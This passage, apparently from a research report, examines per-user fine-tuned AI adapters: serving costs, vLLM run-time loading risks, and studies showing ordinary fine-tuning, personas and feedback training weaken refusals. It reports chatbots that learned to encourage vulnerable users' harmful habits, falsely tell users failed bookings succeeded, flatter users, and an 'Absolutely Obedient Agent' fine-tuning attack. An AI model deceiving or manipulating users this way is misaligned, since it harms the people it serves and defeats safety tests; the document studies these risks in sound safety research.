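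Training costs much more than storage or serving. If each of the million users sent ten requests a day, the average load would be 116 requests per second. About 15 GPUs could handle that at S-LoRA's speed of 7.6 requests per second, though busy hours would require more. But retraining every user's adapter once a week would occupy nearly 2,000 GPUs, at the 20 minutes per adapter that Tan, Liu and Jiang needed for product ratings. The two figures come from different hardware and tasks, so the ratio is rough, but it would have to be off by a factor of more than 100 to change the conclusion. A hypernetwork would avoid most of the training cost.

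### How the server picks a copy

In vLLM, a request specifies an adapter by name in the field normally used for the model name. The provider has to tie that name to the user's login. If it accepted whatever name the user's app sent, Maya's neighbour could ask for Maya's copy and question it about her.

A server can't load a million adapters at startup, so a large deployment has to load them while running. vLLM supports this and can look for an adapter it hasn't loaded in a local folder, on the public site Hugging Face or, with a small extension, in cloud storage. But vLLM warns that run-time loading carries security risks and shouldn't be used in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Anyone who can trigger a load or replace a file in the folder can change the weights behind someone's assistant. KServe's setup instead loads every adapter at startup, which rules out run-time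 loading but suits a fixed set of perhaps a few dozen.

An adapter's name alone also doesn't show which version a safety test covered, because vLLM can replace an adapter with updated weights under the same name without interrupting service. Its documentation gives continuous reinforcement learning as the typical use, but the feature would also suit an overnight update for Maya. The provider could identify the version by recording a fingerprint of the adapter file, a short code computed from its contents, with every test and every answer.

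Serving errors can also change a copy's behaviour even when its training succeeded. Some models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and adapters for them come in two common file layouts. If the operator enables both, vLLM uses a label to determine each file's layout. If the label is wrong, vLLM puts the adapter's weights in the wrong places and produces nonsense without reporting an error. This is easy to notice in a conversation, but an automated test that only counts refusals might miss it.

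Separate adapters make a personal copy easier to test against the base model. The base stays available on the same server, so a tester can send the same prompt to Maya's copy and to the base and compare the answers without running a second full model.

### Who trains weights today

Sheng and colleagues mention assistants for thousands or millions of people as a reason to build such systems, but using adapters for specific tasks is more established. The main example in vLLM's documentation is an adapter that turns questions into database queries. In the design Apple described in 2024, an on-device base model of about 3 billion parameters also has separate adapters for tasks such as summarizing and proofreading, and the phone swaps them as the task changes. Because Apple trains these adapters for tasks and not for the phone's owner, it can test each one before release.

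Engram, a startup, trains adapters on customers' data, mainly for whole teams. Quartz reported its launch in June 2026, with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe training a model for each team on the documents, conversations and feedback in its workspace. They use several kinds of adapter, including LoRA, and several training methods, including reinforcement learning. They want the model to learn a company's projects and habits the way an employee does over several years. The model still looks some things up, and much of the work is deciding which knowledge to train into it and which to keep outside the model.

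Engram trains models for teams, not yet for individual users, though its founders see no technical distinction between the two. Biderman said either would work, but teams are an easier place to start because they have more material and collect it with more discipline. He regards every person's computer and phone as an eventual target, and Lin imagines a world in which everybody has their own model.

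Team adapters raise a problem that personal ones don't. If Engram trains on documents that only some employees may read, the knowledge goes into weights that the whole team uses. A retrieval system can check a user's permission to read a document before adding its text to the prompt. An adapter has no such check, so the company has to decide before training who may have access to which information.

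The founders' main commercial argument is lower cost. Biderman says a trained model could process 100 times fewer tokens because it no longer rereads the same background for each question. He also mentions questions that a trained model answers with 100 tokens where the best frontier models use 100,000, a factor of 1,000. Both figures come from a founder and are based on favourable examples.

Companies that advertise a model for each person say much less about how they make it. In *Welcome to MODEL-1*, Personal AI promises "One Person, One AI", a model that belongs to the user and learns from them over time. In January 2024, the company contrasted small personal language models with the large ones that corporations own. By June 2025, in *From One-Size-Fits-All to Custom Built Models*, it was offering "Personal Language Models" to organizations, and in *The platform of memory* it presents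 the product mainly as memory. The company may well train weights for each customer, but these descriptions would also fit a shared model with a separate store of text for each customer.

PIN AI's app lets users choose an open-source model and runs it on their phone. VentureBeat's *PIN AI launches mobile app* presents the app as an option for people who want a model that retrains itself to their preferences. But a model can run locally without being retrained, and phones generally can't train adapters for the best on-device models, so the claim would need technical details to be convincing. If the claim is true, the fleet is unusual because the company might never hold the copies it would have to test.

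First Person Labs came out of stealth in November 2026 with backing for the idea that models can become more personal. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* contrasts this ambition with ChatGPT's memory and with the notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes on users' preferences and feedback. It remains unclear whether the company trains weights for each user, because the contrast is as compatible with better notes or retrieval as it is with training.

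### What the large assistants do

The documented memory features of ChatGPT and Claude work through text, as do Claude Code's notes, so none of them needs a personal adapter. A provider may separately train its next shared model on users' conversations, but that produces one new model for everybody, which the provider can test before release.

It is unclear whether personalization changes any weights in Google's Gemini or in the personal agents OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Dots more likely uses text memory, but this is only a guess based on OpenAI's use of it in ChatGPT.

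A Google DeepMind study offers only a hint about how Gemini is personalized. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. The study compared an unpersonalized model with two personalized versions, one conditioned on the person's earlier conversations and the other on their answers to a survey. Both personalized versions were given this information as context rather than trained on it. But the researchers may have chosen this method to suit the experiment, and a product team at Google could choose differently.

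### Why text memory has dominated

Some of the explanation is cost, and a rough calculation shows when training would pay. For a model with N parameters, reading one token of a prompt takes about 2N arithmetic operations. Training an adapter on one token takes about 4N, because the error signal also has to travel back through the base model. Suppose that the provider trains on T tokens of history, goes through them E times, and thereby saves M tokens of notes in each later prompt. The training has paid for itself after

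4N·T·E / (2N·M) = 2TE/M requests

If Maya's history has 100,000 tokens, the provider trains on it three times and the adapter replaces 1,000 tokens of notes, the adapter breaks even after 600 requests, or two months at ten requests a day. If the provider retrains on the whole history every week, the adapter never breaks even. Servers can also save the intermediate results for notes that haven't changed, so using text notes takes even less compute.

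By the same formula, a team can break even much sooner than a single user. If a company has 10 million tokens of documents and an adapter saves 100,000 tokens per question, the break-even point is again 600 requests, which a hundred employees asking ten questions a day each would reach within the first day. Engram's training will take more compute than this, since it also has to turn raw documents into useful training examples. Still, the faster break-even is a reason to start with teams, in addition to the one Biderman gives.

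Text is also much easier to correct than weights. If Maya changes her cardiologist, she or the assistant can replace one line in her notes, and the next answer will reflect it. With in-weight memory, the provider has to train in the new name and make sure the old one doesn't come back. Biderman himself says that imprinting frequently changing facts in weights is challenging. This matters less for stable things such as writing style, which people rarely need to correct right away.

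Removing a whole user works differently from removing a single fact. To remove Maya entirely, the provider can delete her adapter, but it must also find and delete any backups and cached copies. If she only wants her assistant to forget her penicillin allergy, the adapter has no separate entry to delete. The surest method is to train a new adapter on her history with the allergy left out, which is possible only if the provider kept that history. Deletion is also a legal duty in some places.

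New base models may be the most serious obstacle to personal adapters for a company that releases models often. A new model can still read a user's notes, but an adapter fits one particular set of weights and, as the *Heirloom* experiments showed, loses accuracy even on a refreshed version of the same model. Adapters that app developers train for Apple's on-device model each work with only one version of it. At OPPU's rate, retraining adapters for a million users would take another 38 years of GPU time after every release, and each new adapter would need testing.

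Engram faces the same difficulty. Its founders need access to a model's weights, which is easiest with open models, and Biderman expects Notion to keep using many models at once. The same notes can go into the prompt of any of them, but each base model would need its own adapter. Users don't yet benefit much from the portability of notes. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), each AI system still builds its own partial picture of the user, and little of it carries over to other tools. This happens because companies keep their records separate, which an export button could fix, whereas moving an adapter to a different model requires new training or a method for translating the weights.

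## Does training on one person's ordinary text weaken safety?

Fine-tuning on harmless text often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. But most of the evidence comes from general training datasets rather than one person's writing. The experiments that trained a separate copy for each real person mostly measured how well the copy fitted that person, so an estimate of how one person's text affects safety has to draw on other kinds of data.

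### The 2023 finding

Much of the later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then used GPT-4 to judge the models' responses to dangerous requests. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it somewhat less for both models. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories where safety consistently fell most.

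Training on very little text weakened safety when the text concerned the assistant's own role. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model called itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carried out harmless requests. No moderation tool they tried flagged any of them. After training on these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to up to 87.3% of the dangerous requests. This was a deliberate attack, and the test prompts also addressed the model by its new name, so the experiment was far from training on an ordinary chat history. But it shows that a filter for harmful content can't be relied on to find text that weakens safety.

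### Five copies trained on the same data

Newer models have the same weakness. Fraser and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca, each with 14,624 question-and-answer pairs and no safety-related questions. They tested every model after each of five passes through the data. Harmful compliance rose at first, and further passes either raised it more or left it high. They describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions released without that training, so the models may have had less safety to lose than a commercial assistant.

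The widest gap between random seeds, from 73% to 82% compliance, came from Llama after four passes through Dolly. Some of these nine points may reflect the test and not the copies, because the models chose their words with some randomness, as assistants normally do. If each of the 440 answers had an independent 77.5% chance of complying, the standard deviation of the score would be

√(0.775 × 0.225 / 440) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points

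Scores from five tests of one unchanged model would then typically span four or five points. The true span is probably smaller, since many prompts get the same verdict every time. Noise in the answers therefore doesn't easily explain the whole gap, although the gaps in the other cases were smaller. This is still the closest available measure of how much copies differ by chance. Two users with identical histories could get copies that differ by several points.

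Fraser and colleagues also checked whether the damage comes from the training process or from the text. They kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less harm. With Dolly's questions, the model was safer after one pass but slightly less safe by the end of training than at the start. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from text that differs from what the model would write.

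The choice of training text therefore matters for a personal copy. If the provider trains the copy on the assistant's side of Maya's old chats, most of the text resembles what the base model would produce. If it trains the copy to write as Maya does, much less of the text does. The experiment suggests that training the copy to write like Maya carries more risk, but it didn't use any real user's messages.

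Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model complied with fewer harmful requests afterward. According to the service's log, OpenAI spent 13 minutes checking the new model against its usage policies before making it available, so the service probably includes safeguards beyond the training itself. But after training on Dolly, the model answered one of the hate-speech prompts with a death threat, which the original model had not done.

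### When a damaged model looks unsafe

Scores like these can mislead if training has damaged the model's ability to answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on a real task, as a developer would, and then report safety alongside ability. They did this for four models, using 1,840 dangerous prompts and an automated judge of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge marked harmful, in each case for the LoRA settings with the highest task accuracy.

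| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Science questions answered with one letter | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two largest increases are the least trustworthy. They occurred in the Qwen models trained to answer with one letter, and the judge often marked single-letter answers as unsafe. In the other results, Qwen3-4B became much safer, the smallest Llama became clearly less safe on yes/no questions, and most of the rest changed by only a few points.

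The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of clearly harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of a model's answers along with their safety. They measured coherence by perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. They also suggest rewriting dangerous requests in the format of the trained task, so that a model trained to answer with letters has to choose between a harmful option and a harmless one.

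### How much text, and how strong the training

A person's history is usually much smaller than Alpaca, and training a personal adapter changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Both differences help preserve safety, but only up to a point. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, updating either all the weights or only a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Besides safety, they measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

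| Training | Llama: harmful responses | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful responses | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama barely better than guessing on the exam, so we can infer little from its 71.2% about a working assistant. The LoRA result for the same data is more worrying because the adapter lowered Llama's exam score by only about three points, yet made harmful responses seven times as common. Qwen's adapter did much less damage under the same conditions.

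Adapters trained on 100 examples did not measurably weaken the safety of these two standard models. But Guo and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama with extra safety training, which gave no harmful responses before LoRA training. After training on 100 examples, they gave harmful responses to 24.5% and 11.0% of requests. So even a new user's copy can become less safe. Maya has used hers for longer, and at ten requests a day, a year of use produces 3,650 exchanges, much closer to 5,000 than to 100. A provider could train on only some of them or use a rank below 32, but these results don't show how much either would help.

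The 44.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 3.6% to 7.8% that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for LoRA on the same Llama model. Their figures come from tasks with one correct answer, whereas Alpaca teaches a model to follow many kinds of instructions. The two studies also used different prompts and judges. Personal chats probably resemble Alpaca more than a science exam, which would favour the more pessimistic 44.8%, but this is a guess.

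Another important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *DataRx* (2026) compares rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 in three models. The higher rate caused a much larger loss of safety on most tasks but generally gave better accuracy. A provider that chose a rate only by how well copies fit their users would therefore tend to choose the more dangerous one. Guo and colleagues used the higher rate for their adapters, and Fraser and colleagues used the lower one.

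Training on a small message history can also weaken safety. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selected the harmless examples most likely to damage safety. The harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples and declined as more were added, possibly because the larger sets contained more irrelevant material. An unusual user with few messages could be at more risk than the average result for 100 examples suggests. Removing the worst examples doesn't solve the problem when training changes all the weights. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety training, and it still gave harmful responses to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

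To study why ordinary text affects refusals so much more than knowledge, Guo and colleagues estimated, at each layer, whether the model favoured a first word that begins a refusal of a harmful request or one that begins compliance. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. Replacing the final layer's output in the fine-tuned model with the corresponding output from the original model restored 96.9% of the refusal signal's original lead.

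The damaged model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but fine-tuning had changed a late step that turns this information into a refusal. This would also explain why some defences need very few examples. The experiment used full fine-tuning, so it isn't certain that a large adapter fails in the same way.

### Adapters trained on real people's text

*From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to Maya's case. The researchers collected the Google search histories of 515 volunteers, downloaded the visited pages, and turned each history into a body of German text. They then trained a separate adapter on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for each of 150 of the volunteers. The adapters had rank 16 and used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Each adapter was trained for up to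 ten passes, stopping earlier if it no longer improved on pages held back from the same person's history.

The adapters learned something personal. On held-out pages from the same person's history, an adapter lowered the loss by 0.380 per token, so the model gave each correct token a probability about 46% higher on average. On other people's pages, the reduction was 0.273, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the gain was therefore general, such as better German or more familiarity with web pages, and the rest was specific to the person.

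The adapted models could no longer follow a simple instruction about how to answer. When Wigbels and colleagues scored a multiple-choice control test by the letter each model chose, the adapted models did no better than chance. When they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, the same models got 70% to 72% right and the base model got 50%, so the adapted models had become better at recognizing the answer. Training on running text is known to weaken instruction-following, because it rewards a model for continuing the text rather than doing what someone asks.

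Models also learn to refuse when developers train them to be assistants, so these adapters may well have weakened refusal, but Wigbels and colleagues didn't test this. A test would need the coherence check that Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, because a model that continues a request for bomb instructions as if it were text on a web page hasn't refused, but it hasn't necessarily helped either. Search histories are also an imperfect stand-in for Maya's messages, because they contain what people read, most of which was written by others.

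Experiments with real users' text have so far shown that an adapter can lose the ability to follow instructions as it learns one person's writing. The measured drops in refusal come from training on instruction datasets, school tasks and fictional characters, so applying those results to real users is extrapolation.

### One voice instead of many

The fictional characters are the most useful of these substitutes, because each copy learns a single voice. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on the dialogue of 95 characters. Before training, the model refused 98.5% of a set of 520 harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies refused 74.8% on average, but some characters did much more damage than others:

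| Copy trained as | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% |

These copies came from the same base model and procedure, yet they differ by up to 70 points. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, the widest gap between random seeds was nine points. That experiment used different models and tests, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as 70 points.

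*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the content of the training text weakens safety. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on role-play data and increased the share of villains' dialogue from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, safety scores fell steadily, while the model got better at playing its roles. This is a problem for providers, because a copy that imitates an aggressive user more faithfully can score better on personalization even if it is less safe.

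The drop in refusals also varies with the base model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training for ten characters on three models and averaged the refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests. The average fell from 95.1% to 73.0% for Llama-3, from 94.3% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5, and from 98.1% to 91.4% for Gemma-2.

Some of the lost refusals may be less dangerous than they look, because Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a model refused, not whether its answer was useful. A copy that responds to a request for a weapon with a page of Freddy Krueger's threats counts as a failure even if the page contains no instructions.

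Maya is presumably more like Queen Catherine or Stephen Hawking than Freddy Krueger. For those two characters, refusals fell by about 5 and 10 points. A fleet with a million users will also include people who write horror fiction or send abusive messages every day, and an average over all users would not show what happens to their copies. But nearly everyone's real messages are less extreme than a film villain's lines, so the range among users is probably narrower than 70 points.

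A single writer's style may not be harmful in itself. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned much larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, to expand plot summaries into the text of novels. Training only on Haruki Murakami's books weakened the safeguards against copying so much that the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on random pairs of authors had a similar effect, so the effect didn't depend on one writer's style. Synthetic text had much less effect, which fits what Fraser and colleagues found with self-generated answers. The study suggests that large models can also be damaged in this way. But the training task was very close to the behaviour that the safeguard was meant to prevent, and copying a novel is a different kind of failure from helping with a crime.

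### Emotional text and traits that spread

Personal messages are often emotional, and a warm tone can make a copy less honest without making it less likely to refuse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models became less reliable and more sycophantic after training on responses that a model had rewritten to be more caring and intimate. The rewriting model was told to keep every fact unchanged, but it was also told to validate the user's feelings, which is already a step toward flattery. A copy that learns to match an affectionate user's tone could become sycophantic in the same way, even if the user's messages contain no false statements.

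Such habits tend to spread beyond the subject in which a model learned them. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned a character from examples in a single subject and then answered questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and the habit of confidently making things up carried over strongly, but malice carried over much less.

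Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this spread follows a fairly regular pattern. They trained five models on either sycophantic or unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so a model that flattered users in 30% of its legal answers would do so in about 30% of its medical or financial ones. Unsafe advice usually spread less. When the training data was about extreme sports and the test was about medicine, β was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of the five models.

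Using a low-rank adapter doesn't confine a trait to the subject it was trained on. Mukherjee and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in one model, and β differed by at most 0.13. A small adapter can limit the spread by learning the trait less well, but if it learns to flatter Maya about her travel plans, that will probably also affect its answers about her penicillin allergy. All the training data was deliberately sycophantic or unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person's ordinary text would teach such a trait.

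A persona in the prompt can also weaken refusals, but the effect may wear off. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona complied with more harmful requests at the start of a conversation, then behaved more like the unmodified model as the conversation went on. An adapter contributes to every word the model writes, so there is less reason to expect its effect to fade.

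## Does training on one person's preferences weaken safety?

Preference updates can weaken safety even if the user never asks for anything harmful, because people don't always rate the safest answer highest. The closest measurement to per-user training showed a moderate loss of safety, but it tested reward models rather than assistants. The most worrying result, a chatbot that learned to manipulate vulnerable users, comes from experiments with one shared model and simulated users.

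### The personalization tax

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "personalization tax" for the loss of safety or general ability that comes with fitting a model to one user. They compared eight ways of predicting personal preferences, from a separate reward model for each person to a single model that receives the user's ID or earlier choices as extra input. To measure the tax, they fine-tuned a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning on people's choices, using rank-16 LoRA adapters.

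The choices came from three datasets. In Reddit TL;DR, the five most active annotators picked the better of two summaries of Reddit posts. Personal-LLM has eight artificial users, each an existing reward model. P-SOUPS has six invented users with opposite tastes in expertise, amount of information and style.

Dong and colleagues then tested the models on RewardBench, where a reward model scores a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Before the extra training, accuracy on the safety questions was 92%.

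| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagreed | Safety accuracy, one model for all users | Safety accuracy, one model per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 87% | 93% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 83% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 70% | 82% |

Dong and colleagues' headline figure is a safety loss of up to 20%, but the models trained for one user lost at most 10 points. The largest loss, 22 points, occurred in the model trained on all users' choices together and in a version that also received the user's ID but did not use it. Reasoning followed the same pattern. On P-SOUPS, it fell from 84% to 77% with one model per user and to 58% with one model for all users. A 10-point loss is still serious, because the share of safety pairs ranked wrongly rose from 8% to 18%.

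Disagreement among users probably harms the pooled model because it makes the training data contradictory. If half the users prefer answer A and half prefer B, the reward model lowers its loss by giving both answers the same score. After many such examples, it may also stop distinguishing answers that it used to rank correctly. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model lost some of its earlier ability and still predicted users' choices with only 49% accuracy, no better than guessing.

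Training a model for one user avoids these contradictions. But if that user's taste is far from the average taste the original model learned, training has to change the model more. On Reddit TL;DR, users mostly agree, so the model had little to learn from personal training. Its accuracy in predicting their choices stayed at 65%, and safety held steady.

However, three datasets are too few to establish this explanation. If we count only pairs on which at least 30% of users dissented, Reddit TL;DR was more contested than Personal-LLM (27% of pairs compared with 16%), yet only training on Personal-LLM reduced safety. Reddit TL;DR also differs in being the only dataset with human users and in covering only summaries.

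These results don't directly show how Maya's assistant would behave, because the provider would still have to train her copy on the reward model's scores. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model could prevent most of the damage, while a weak one could let the copy learn to give answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The experiments also used Llama 2, an old model, and the main tests used at least 1,000 comparisons per user, far more than most people would supply. On the other hand, a tax appeared even though the invented users in P-SOUPS differed only in harmless tastes and none had asked for less safety.

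Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is slightly reassuring about assistants. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* found that changes in safety varied much less after direct preference optimization (standard deviation 3.45) than after training on example answers (9.85), although the typical change was similar. However, none of those models was trained on data from a single person.

### Learning whom to manipulate

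Much of the worry about manipulation comes from a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, who rated its answers. Training then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot talked to users in the next round.

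Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a flight or ticket booking failed, users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that it had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to try it.
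- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model was almost entirely safe at first in most settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users vulnerable and had the others reward good advice. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

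The obvious remedies worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy setting even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even in runs where all users rewarded harmful answers. Those runs are the closest to a personal copy with one vulnerable user, so a provider that ran the same tests on such a copy might find nothing wrong.

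In a footnote, Williams and colleagues predict that training an adapter for each user would make these effects worse. They didn't test this, but a simple calculation supports it for some users. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 point and lowers everyone else's by 1. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, the average rating changes by

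0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

Training then discourages the behaviour. A shared model avoids this penalty only if something in the conversation reveals which users are vulnerable. A personal copy whose only rater is vulnerable doesn't need such a clue, because the change is +1 and training encourages the behaviour from the start.

Separate copies protect users from one another's feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a shared model spread false information. With per-user copies, the false information would stay in the attacker's copy unless the provider also used the feedback to train parts of the model that all copies share.

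One reason to doubt Williams and colleagues' prediction is the amount of training. Their therapy setting alone had 76,800 different opening situations, and no real user will rate nearly that many conversations. The simulated ratings were also much more consistent than a person's would be.

### Feedback from real users

Later evidence from real users shows milder versions of the same problem, again in shared models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the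 users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised more personalization features to give users control. Settings that users choose could help, but personalization learned from their ratings would rely on the same kind of feedback.

Meta measured the trade-off more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested versions of it on at least a million live prompts each. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower and its safety score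 also fell. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, because users often give a heart to a warm goodbye.

The reward model also scored some appropriate refusals too low, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Preference updates for Maya would probably have the same bias if each refusal annoyed her slightly, even if she never wanted a less safe assistant.

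*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how such a bias grows during training. In a simple case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores g points higher than every answer that corrects it. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(g/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

When g and β both equal 1, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 40%, or from 1% to 2.7%. A base model that assigns high probability to the right answer is therefore harder to make sycophantic.

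The size of g depends on who gives the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices and found only a weak general preference for agreement. In the collection with the strongest effect, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which is appropriate. On invalid moral claims, people in one collection clearly favoured agreement, while those in another slightly favoured disagreement.

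Most users may train their copies only slightly toward flattery, but the users who most dislike correction would get the most sycophantic copies. A shared reward model averages their preferences with those of people who enjoy being corrected, while a personal one learns from their preferences alone.

Automated ratings can also introduce a bias toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B using another model as the judge, with instructions to favour either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, so the gap for a typical value would be smaller. Still, a provider would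 be doing something similar if it told a judge model that "Maya likes supportive answers."

### Sycophancy without any training

Information about the user in the prompt can also make a model sycophantic. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called PRISK for *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* and ran it on 13 models without changing their weights. Each model answered questions with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved past conversations, or with both. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences.

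PRISK scores models from 0 to 100 on irrelevant personalization, narrowed options, and sycophancy, with higher scores being better. The score for irrelevant personalization falls when an answer includes personal details that the question doesn't call for. For narrowed options, Wang and colleagues collected the suggestions that models gave to 50 personas on 100 advice questions, marked which ones would be useful to each persona, and measured the share of those useful suggestions that an answer included. For sycophancy, a judge model rated how far an answer shifted toward the user's preferences compared with a general answer.

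| Effect | Average score without user information | With profile and past conversations | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Narrowed options | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

The 61.7% figure measures a fall in scores, not the share of users who received a harmful answer. A model with no information about the user can hardly mention irrelevant personal details, so the first score starts at 100 almost by definition. People want some narrowing from personalization, and a drift toward someone's preferences may be harmless in a question about holidays. The results also varied widely between models. For irrelevant personalization, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 15.6.

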